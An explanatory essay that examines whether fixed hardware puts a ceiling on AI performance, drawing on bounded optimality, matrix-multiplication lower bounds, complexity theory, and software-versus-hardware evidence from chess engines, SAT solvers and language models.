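# Does fixed hardware put a ceiling on AI performance, and how far above human ability do physical limits lie?

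## The ceiling argument and the terms it uses

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on physical hardware, which has a limited number of parts that switch at a limited speed. Does fixed hardware put a maximum on how well AI can perform, and if so, how far above human ability is it? The answer matters for forecasts because if the maximum is close, better software will soon stop helping and AI will settle near the level of the people who build it, whereas if it is distant, improvement could continue long past that level.

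The question developed alongside an older debate about the "technological singularity", a supposed point at which machines start to redesign themselves and their intelligence quickly grows far beyond ours. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) traces the idea to a conversation with John von Neumann that Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958, and to I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which each machine designs a better one. The ceiling argument is a reply to such predictions. Someone who accepts it can agree that machines will improve themselves but deny that this will take them very far.

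### The argument in four steps

1. A computer of fixed size can run only finitely many programs, so for any given task one of them is the best it can run.
2. Improvement brings software closer to that best program, with diminishing returns: each further unit of effort adds less than the one before.
3. The best program performs close to human ability, or close to the ability of present AI.
4. AI will therefore not go far beyond human ability.

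The existence of a best program (step 1) is a matter of logic. A finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest score. Computer scientists call a program "bounded optimal" if it is the best one for a given machine in a given environment. The proof that a highest score exists doesn't show what that score is, since the same proof applies to a pocket calculator and to a computer the size of a planet.

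Step 2 is partly a logical claim and partly an empirical one. A climb through finitely many programs must end somewhere, but the gains need not shrink on the way, since the last improvement could be the largest. Walsh gives an example in which they do shrink. If each generation of a system improves by half as much as the previous one, the system can improve forever without getting past double its original intelligence. (This assumes that the first gain is half the starting level, so the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which approaches 2.) Only data can settle whether real AI research follows such a curve, and how far along it the field has come. The recent data show little sign of a slowdown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that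 capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no strong diminishing returns. But this evidence covers a whole company, which can buy more chips, so it does not isolate what better software achieves on one unchanging machine.

Only step 3 is distinctive to the argument. It claims that the best program lies close to human ability, which is a question of measurement. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) gave perhaps the clearest version of the argument. He reasons that temperature, speed and space are all finite as far as science knows, so intelligence is presumably finite too, and then asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" This is a fair challenge to people who assume an infinite scale, but weak support for a nearby limit, because finiteness alone doesn't show where the limit is.

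Kelly also weakens his own suggestion. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity, and points out that squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns and that calculators beat everyone at arithmetic. If he is right, people are not at the maximum in memory or arithmetic, and anyone defending a ceiling near human ability has to defend it separately for each kind of task.

The conclusion in step 4 would follow if the first three steps were true and the hardware also never changed.

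### Compute, effective compute and the efficient frontier

Compute is the amount of calculation a system performs. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers stored with limited digits. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and FLOP/J is the number per joule of energy. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about the physics of computation, puts a high-end graphics chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that rate, the chip would perform nearly 10²⁰ FLOP in a day.

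Quantities in this subject differ so widely that writers compare them by orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders are a factor of a hundred and twelve are a factor of a trillion. Many estimates in this field are off by at least two orders of magnitude.

Better software lets the same chips do more, and effective compute takes this into account. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the compute used in training, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same result with half the FLOP, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, because the old method would have needed that much.

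The multiplier can vary with scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without the scale and the older method used as the baseline. Because effective compute measures resources, a system with a thousand times as much of it as another need not be a thousand times better at anything.

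The efficient frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, is the set of designs that cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another. For example, a heavier car protects its passengers better in a crash but burns more fuel. The designer of an early, clumsy car can improve both safety and fuel economy by removing mistakes. After decades of work the mistakes are gone, and any further gain in safety means burning more fuel.

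Cannell uses the car example to distinguish the best design for a given purpose and set of materials from the best that physics allows. A car is far slower than light, but nobody calls it badly designed for that reason. Physics may allow a far better design, but only with sacrifices in size, cost or reliability. Cannell thinks the human brain is in roughly this position, close to the best that cells can do but still orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit on energy use. People who call the brain "near-optimal" may therefore agree on every measurement with people who call it "nowhere near the limits."

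There is a best program for any single score, but if users care about both accuracy and speed, the frontier may contain many programs that trade one for the other, with none best overall.

### The ceilings of one machine, of all machines and of a task

A ceiling is the highest performance any program could reach on a specified machine and task. The argument starts with this kind of ceiling but ends with a claim about AI in general, and much of its appeal depends on readers overlooking this shift.

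Video games illustrate the difference. According to Cannell, programmers exhausted the potential of the old Atari hardware long ago, and even a clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern graphics engine running on an Atari 2600. The console had a ceiling, which its programmers more or less reached, but games kept improving because manufacturers built new consoles.

The ceiling on all the machines humanity could build is a separate matter that depends on physics, materials and energy. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three ways to raise effective compute: better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. Only better software is available to someone with a fixed machine. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the remaining room at about 12 orders of magnitude for software, about 6 for chip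 technology and about 5 for chip production with energy captured on Earth. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the software figure in particular rests on a chain of guesses. If the estimates are roughly right, chip technology and production could still add about 11 orders of magnitude even if one machine were proven to have reached its ceiling.

Some limits come from the task rather than the hardware. Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved completely. Once a program plays checkers perfectly, no larger computer can play it better. The AI researcher François Chollet is referring to this kind of limit when he compares gains in intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Alex Towell quotes and disputes that remark in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

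Test scores can stop rising for different reasons. The program may be doing as well as its hardware allows, or it may have reached the test's maximum score. Or there may be no ceiling, and the programmers may have run out of ideas for now. Only the first explanation would support the ceiling argument, and only for that machine.

### What counts as human ability

Human ability here means the ability of a single expert in the task, working without AI, unless a team or particular tools are named. Studies that measure AI against people usually use a similar standard. For example, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then rated each AI model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

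The answer also depends on which human standard is used. Walsh remarks that human intelligence is better described as a probability distribution than as a point, and asks whether a machine has to pass the average person or the smartest one who ever lived. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether "everything a human can do" is a sensible yardstick, since people may not be truly general. Organisations complicate the comparison further, because large ones design modern processors and sequence genomes from scratch, which no single person can do. A machine could thus be far more capable than any individual expert but less capable than a good company.

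Tools matter even more, because they keep changing. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models to help, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. If "human ability" included help from the latest AI assistant, it would rise as AI improved, and AI could never get far ahead of it.

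In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no unaided expert had managed to prove since 1859. Williams (2026) describes the work in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

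The proof came from an expert using a tool, so it is weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Results that need only one prompt depend much less on the user. AI models have done less well on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A defender of a nearby ceiling could cite tasks like these, but would need to explain why the gap reflects a limit rather than just the current state of training.

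### Two starting positions

Most of the discussion starts from two published positions, one by Walsh and one by the writer Luke Muehlhauser. Walsh accepts that physical laws will limit any thinking machine, and allows that intelligence may have further limits that emerge from its complexity. He sees no reason to suppose that people are at or near the limit, or that the limit must be far above them. He doubted runaway growth, but in the same paper he predicted machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. His position is sometimes mistaken for scepticism about superhuman AI.

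Muehlhauser is much more confident. In *Plenty of Room Above Us* he describes the human level as "not a natural plateau" and as an accident of evolution, which had to work with slow neurons and with skulls small enough to pass through a birth canal. A machine can be as large as a building and send signals millions of times faster than an axon, and its designers can inspect and edit its workings. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that human brains are not near the limits of physical possibility and that machines could get near those limits.

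Muehlhauser's reasons count against the idea that human ability is a natural maximum, since limits such as the width of the birth canal don't apply to computers. But they mostly concern speed, size and access, while Walsh's doubt is about intelligence. Walsh borrows the novelist Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. A machine with a million times the speed of a brain would not necessarily have far more ability than a person, and neither author measures how much ability the extra speed would add.

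## Why every fixed computer has a best possible program

A computer's memory consists of bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. Each added bit doubles the number of possible states, so a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ of them. A program is stored as one of these states, so the machine can run at most 2ⁿ different programs. Far fewer are useful, because most patterns of bits are gibberish.

Any score, such as the average number of points a program earns in an exam, gives each program one number. The machine can run only finitely many programs, so there is a highest score among them. A program with that score is the best one the machine can run, although several may tie.

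A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits, at 8 billion bits per gigabyte, so the number of possible programs is 2 to the power 6.4 × 10¹¹. That is about 10 to the power 1.9 × 10¹¹, or a 1 followed by about 190 billion zeros. Testing a trillion programs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰ of them.

The count includes programs that rewrite themselves. The starting version of such a program is one of the 2ⁿ states, and its score includes whatever its later versions achieve on the same chip. Self-improvement therefore cannot lift a program above the ceiling. A program can exceed the ceiling by using a second computer over the internet, but then it is no longer running only on the fixed hardware.

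The proof depends on the set of programs being finite. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch describes an endless series of algorithms in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Their running times grow as n^2.1, n^2.01, n^2.001 and so on, where n is the size of the problem. Each algorithm is faster than the one before it on large problems, so none is the fastest. A fixed memory has room for only finitely many of them.

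### What the count leaves open

Counting the possible programs doesn't show how high the best score is, because the count doesn't depend on what the programs do, but we can find some lower bounds in other ways. The best program is at least as good as any program that people already run on the machine. Chess programs on an ordinary PC beat every grandmaster, so the PC's ceiling for chess is above human ability. If a larger machine can run everything that a smaller one can, its ceiling is at least as high.

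Forethought expects large gains from software, but it concedes that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite (though enormous) number of algorithms. This limits how intelligent an AI on that hardware could be, and software progress must slow down as the limit gets close. Forethought allows that other limits may be well below this one, but it suspects that the limit is far above the first AI systems able to take over AI research from people. One reason is that humans are presumably just the first species intelligent enough for science, and they still gain from larger populations and more specialisation. Forethought also expects that training such systems will take orders of magnitude more calculation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

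Forethought's point about training is the most relevant to a fixed machine because it concerns waste in the software, but it depends on very uncertain estimates of how much the brain calculates. The rest of Forethought's case is about whether human ability is a natural maximum, not how well a given chip is used.

### Bounded optimality

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian precisely defined the best program for a machine in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They divide an agent into a machine M and a program l that runs on it, and write L(M) for the finite set of programs that M can run. The program's value, V(l, M, E), is the designer's score for the whole history of events that results when the program acts in an environment E. If the program may meet several environments, its value is the average across them, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is the l in L(M) with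 the highest value.

They proposed this because the older ideal, an agent that takes the best possible action at every moment, leaves out the time needed to calculate that action. In principle, a chess program can find the best move by following every line of play to the end of the game, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on the clock. Some program must still do best under tournament rules, even though none can play perfectly. Russell and Subramanian count the possible programs for a PC with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ (about 67 million) bits. At least one of the 2 to the power 67 million programs has the best expected results against grandmasters, though they don't identify it.

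The best program depends on the machine, the environment and the score. The paper's main example is a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it can use one of three reading methods, with qualities and running times taken from a small worked example in the same paper. The table gives each method's expected quality, counting an unfinished reading as zero.

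| Reading method | Next letter after 6 seconds | Next letter after 8 seconds | Next letter at a random time within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, quality 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds, quality 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds, quality 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

With a 6-second gap the 5-second method is best, and with an 8-second gap the 7-second method is. If the next letter comes at random, the 7-second method meets the deadline only 30% of the time, and the 5-second method is best again. On a processor twice as fast, the 7-second method takes 3.5 seconds and is best in all three columns.

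The best choice of ordinary software also depends on how performance is scored. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, compares two ways of sorting a list, merge sort and Quicksort. Quicksort is usually faster, but merge sort has the better speed guarantee for the worst possible list, so a programmer who fears that an attacker will choose the lists has reason to prefer merge sort.

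If the designer of the mail sorter wants both speed and quality but has not decided how to trade one for the other, there is no single best method. None of the three is both faster and better than another, so all of them are on the efficient frontier. (A method that took 6 seconds and had a quality of 0.4 would not be, because the 5-second method is faster and better.) There is a single best method again if the designer subtracts a fixed number of points for each second a method takes. At 0.05 points per second, the three methods score 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slowest is best.

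The designer chooses that trade-off, and the hardware does not determine it. Defining "general intelligence" requires the same kind of choice across many more tasks. Someone has to decide how much a good translation is worth compared with a correct proof before calling one program the most intelligent that a chip can run, and the best program may be different under a different weighting.

### How researchers locate a limit

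To locate a limit exactly, researchers need a method that reaches a certain level and a proof that no method can do better. They have both for checkers. Yampolskiy cites the 2007 paper *Checkers Is Solved*, in which Jonathan Schaeffer and seven colleagues showed that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw, so no future computer can force a win. But a program that never loses may not win as often as possible against opponents who make mistakes, so the limit depends on how performance is scored.

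Limits on speed are much harder to find. The best recent example is matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns computes n² entries using n multiplications each, or n³ multiplications in total. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), people believed for centuries that this was the fastest method.

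In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He had reportedly set out to prove that eight were necessary. To apply his method to larger matrices, the computer cuts each one into four blocks, multiplies the blocks using seven products, and computes each of those products the same way until only single numbers remain. Doubling the size of the matrices therefore multiplies the number of multiplications by seven, so the total for n-by-n matrices grows as about n^2.81. Strassen's method needs more additions than the standard one, but these do not affect the exponent.

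Researchers then spent decades lowering the exponent. It reached 2.376 in 1990, and by 2024 they had lowered it by only about another 0.005. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 25 times as large as the drop from 1990 to 2024. The earlier gains had shrunk mostly because of the methods in use, so they were poor evidence that the exponent was close to its limit.

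Progress could have stalled again at the new figure. The mathematicians Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that OpenAI's kind of argument could not get below 9/4, or 2.25, but left open whether other kinds could. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he would have taken a few weeks without progress as a sign that 2.25 was the limit, and that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

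On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof, which works by contradiction. If some algorithm had a lower exponent, it could repeatedly shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would then become smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so the faster algorithm cannot exist.

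OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside group rebuilt that version in December and confirmed it with two separate checking programs. Lower-bound proofs of this kind are rare. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

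### What the matrix result means for a real chip

For n = 10,000, the school method needs n³ = 10¹² multiplications. Strassen's exponent gives about 1.7 × 10¹¹, and an exponent of 2.25 gives 10⁹, a thousand times fewer than the school method. These figures leave out constant factors, the fixed multipliers in front of the power of n. The exponent describes how the work grows as n increases without limit, so a method can have the best possible exponent and still be useless at every size anyone needs.

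*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turns OpenAI's October argument into an explicit algorithm and calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. At two bytes per number, the largest square matrix that fits in the 80-gigabyte chip's memory has about 200,000 rows. At that size n³ is about 9,500 times n^2.25, so an n^2.25 method with a constant larger than 9,500 would be slower than the school method on every matrix the chip could hold.

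The lower bound applies at practical sizes, and it limits a task that AI chips perform constantly. According to Maier, the OpenAI paper shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, for any n from 2 upwards. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, so no method could improve on the school method by more than a factor of 2,000. Forethought estimates that software has 12 orders of magnitude of room for improvement, and almost all of that would have to come from something other than faster exact multiplication of matrices this size.

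Such sources exist because the theorem is about the exact product of two arbitrary matrices. A neural network can work with rounded numbers or with matrices that are mostly zeros, and its designers can replace it with a smaller network that reaches the same answers. The theorem gives the minimum resources needed for one operation, but it doesn't limit what a well-designed program could achieve with a billion of them.

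### Do hard problems limit intelligence?

A broader version of the ceiling argument comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. For some problems, it grows extremely fast. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is "NP-hard", and nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of cities.

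For some problems, researchers can now prove that no such method exists within a given type of computation. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI about the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n matrix by a formula much like the determinant's. The proofs show that circuits that only add and multiply cannot calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n, though they can calculate the determinant that way.

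Gwern reconstructs the argument that complexity limits AI, drawing on several critics of AI forecasts, mainly the writer Ramez Naam. According to this argument, most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are hard in this sense, so anyone can solve them only at small sizes. A better agent will manage slightly larger sizes and earn slightly larger rewards, and the long-term effects will also be small. Naam points out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to simulate.

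Naam also applies the idea to AI that designs AI. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the first AI's level. Gwern objects that this cannot be right as it stands, because the AI could reach 100% by copying itself.

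The argument is strong for problems that need exact answers and whose difficulty actually grows exponentially. If each extra city doubled the work, a trillion times more compute would handle only 40 more cities. But Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains just as it limits computers, and that to outperform us, machines would need only better imperfect shortcuts than the ones we evolved. A limit that applies equally to brains and chips is no reason to expect the best program for a chip to perform at the level of a brain. Go, for example, is formally a very hard problem, yet machines play it far better than people.

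Gwern's other objections are that hardness results usually concern finding exact answers in the worst case, while practical work mostly involves finding good answers in typical cases. Programs have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a gap that hardly matters to a delivery company.

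In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (Aaronson 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*). The result implies that for a large group of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method already provides. This weakens Gwern's point about approximation for those problems, but it doesn't affect his point about typical cases, because this result, too, is about the worst case.

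An agent can also avoid a hard problem by changing it. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that sees less well than a human worker. If the owner puts barcodes on the floor, the robot always knows where it is without having to solve vision. Walsh raised a more extreme obstacle, undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case, however fast it runs. Yampolskiy replies that superintelligence does not require solving them, and that plenty of solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty.

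Gwern adds that Naam's calculation leaves out a powerful agent's ability to acquire more computers. On a fixed machine, however, the assumption of fixed resources is correct. Gwern also notes that optimised code and specialised hardware can improve speed by several orders of magnitude, and someone who can't replace the chip can still optimise the code.

Gwern's last objection is that even if an AI is only slightly better at each task, the consequences need not be small. A horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second takes the whole prize. Advantages also add up over repeated contests, so a player who wins 94% of single games wins about 99.8% of best-of-five matches. This is a good reply to the claim that AI will have little effect on the world, but it concerns rewards rather than ability, since a program can win nearly every match while being only a little more able than its opponent.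 Gwern concludes that complexity classes are too general to establish much about ability in either direction, and that anyone deriving a limit from them would have to connect the efficiency of actual algorithms to performance on actual tasks.

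## How far current software is from the best a given machine could run

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell argues against an idea popularised by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI could rise from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. New chips take months or years to arrive, so most of such a jump would have to come from better software on existing machines. Cannell considers this possible but unlikely, because he thinks software for intelligence is already fairly near the efficient frontier.

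### Cannell's argument

Cannell thinks that software, like cars, starts far from the efficient frontier and approaches it as the field matures, but that software gets there quickly. His example is video games. Every few years manufacturers released hardware with several times the speed and memory of the last generation, and programmers such as John Carmack soon got close to the best possible results on it, rather than taking decades. He thinks that Unreal Engine 5 is out of reach for the Atari 2600, his extreme case, and even for the GeForce 2, a graphics card from 2000.

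Cannell also points to biology, where evolution tested circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in several distant lineages. Human researchers searched the same space much faster and also arrived at neural networks. Cannell concludes that a design better by many orders of magnitude would have to be very hard to find. It would also have to differ radically from current designs, work for every kind of task, and run well on chips that manufacturers increasingly build for neural networks. He takes each year without such a discovery as further evidence that no such design exists. He has himself found potential for perhaps a few orders of magnitude of improvement, but he expects developers to need much of it just to build powerful general AI.

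This is a good reason to doubt an overnight jump, but it is weaker evidence about how much room remains in total. Researchers knew about the brain when they designed neural networks, and Cannell says they copied much of evolution's search, so evolution and researchers did not arrive at neural networks independently. "Neural network" is also a broad category, and some networks need many times more compute than others for the same result.

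The video game example also has a weakness, because programmers had commercial reasons to move on when a new console came out and may have left some of the old one's potential unused. Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* lists a 2026 project that runs a transformer with 25,000 parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. A network that small can do very little, but this use for the machine took more than 40 years to find.

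One reader of Cannell's essay objected that Einstein's brain had about the same computing power as an average brain but produced far more science, and asked why software couldn't improve in the same way. Cannell replied that the most intelligent people show the upper potential of the brain, and that this potential levels off. About 100 billion people have lived, he argued, and there is no sign that any of them was ten times as able as John von Neumann. If he is right, the brain has a ceiling not far above its best examples, but that would not tell us where a chip's ceiling lies.

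### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess offers a more direct test because players have ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2850. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how little hardware a modern program would need to play at that level.

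Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate a slow computer, he limited the number of positions that Stockfish could examine, then used old benchmarks to convert these limits into processor speeds. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 ran about 70 million. If anyone had known how to program it, an ordinary PC could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates the maximum gain from better software at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

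The simulation gave the slow machines as much memory as the fast ones, which a real 486 would not have had. This probably matters little, because Hippke later found that memory changes ratings by only a few points. More importantly, the gain shrinks on still slower machines, such as the 386 PCs of the 1980s, where no program can do much. He guesses that even future programs will not gain more than three orders of magnitude on a very slow machine.

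Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* gives a more extreme comparison. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament with a performance rating of 2898. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million. This ratio of 10,000 overstates the reduction in compute, because programs differ in how much they calculate per position. The rating is also not very reliable, since it comes from a single tournament.

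Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Over the same eight years, the best processor for under $1,000 became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. Hippke estimates that better software accounts for 50–70% of the rise in ratings. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less. In a longer version of the post, he notes that no fixed percentage can be right for every period, because extra compute adds fewer rating points as machines get faster.

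These results don't fit Cannell's claim that programmers quickly exhaust a machine. People had been writing chess programs since 1956, and nearly 60 years later they still found a 32-fold improvement in eight years. One of the changes was a new idea, a small neural network that runs well on ordinary processors. In August 2020, shortly before Stockfish's programmers added it, Hippke suspected that chess software was running into diminishing returns on slow machines, and he had found that chess programs with neural networks did worse than Stockfish on them. The size of the gains, however, is consistent with Cannell's "few" orders of magnitude.

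### New SAT solvers against new hardware

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares 20 years of software progress with 20 years of hardware progress. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Companies use these solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. The paper compares new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III to old solvers on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. Solvers had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems that each solver finished on each computer.

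| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. All six solvers search for a solution and, at each dead end, record the combination of choices that led there so as not to repeat it. Refinements of this basic method raised the average on the 1999 computer from 53 problems to 94.

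The same refinements helped much more on the new computer, where the average rose from 80 to 191. The clearest example is MapleSat, which was the best of the six on the 2019 computer but barely beat Grasp, a solver 23 years older, on the 1999 computer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar possibility about chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, where he asked whether programmers had mainly learned to exploit better hardware. SAT solver programmers seem to have done a good deal of that, but also to have made many improvements that help on older machines.

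The contest was a little unfair to the hardware team because Fichte and colleagues allowed only solvers that run on a single processor core, which left the 2019 machine's other cores unused. They also warn that a different set of problems could give a different result.

### Language models with the same training compute

In response to evidence from games, Cannell argues that Go is so simple that a very small network can learn all there is to predict about it, and a larger one gains nothing. He says the real world is vastly more complex, so larger networks keep improving. On this view, clever design can make a chess program compact in a way that a general intelligence cannot be. Language models are a better test than games because they deal with a much wider range of subjects.

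Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models: GPT-3 from 2020, which has 175 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, which has about 20 billion. They took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. Epoch AI looks at how much compute older models needed to reach a given score and infers that software became 2 to 5 times as efficient each year.

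Broader estimates vary widely. Epoch AI surveyed estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The central estimates run from about 3 to 20 times, with error bars from 1.1 to 300 times. Epoch AI's own best guess, for all stages of training together, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Some methods, such as extrapolating from two models released close together, give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

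Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one model design and one set of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with equal amounts of compute, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. When both changed together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, rather than the 44 that multiplying the two gains would give.

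Patel and Han caution that their runs were small. Many of the improved designs were meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small runs can't show. Most of the newer text came from better filtering of the same web pages, and filtering can achieve only so much. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data.

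Improvements from better training data count as gains on fixed hardware, because a trained model's parameters are part of the program that the machine runs. The machine's ceiling depends only on the best program it could run, not on how anyone found that program. The parameters can even come from a much larger computer. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the original.

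A machine can run models that it could not have trained by itself. Nearly all estimates of algorithmic progress concern learning, because they count training compute. When a small model learned from a larger one, these estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger one, which exaggerates the progress. This omission does not affect the ceiling of the machine that runs the small model.

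### Gains that appear only at large scale

The best-known estimate of progress in training comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They examined hundreds of published models and concluded that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their main calculation treats an improvement as equally valuable at every scale. They had tested whether improvements change how steeply performance rises with model size and data, and found a negligible effect.

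Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could not reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in small-scale experiments. They trained small Transformers and removed the improvements of the past decade one at a time. Most had increased training efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

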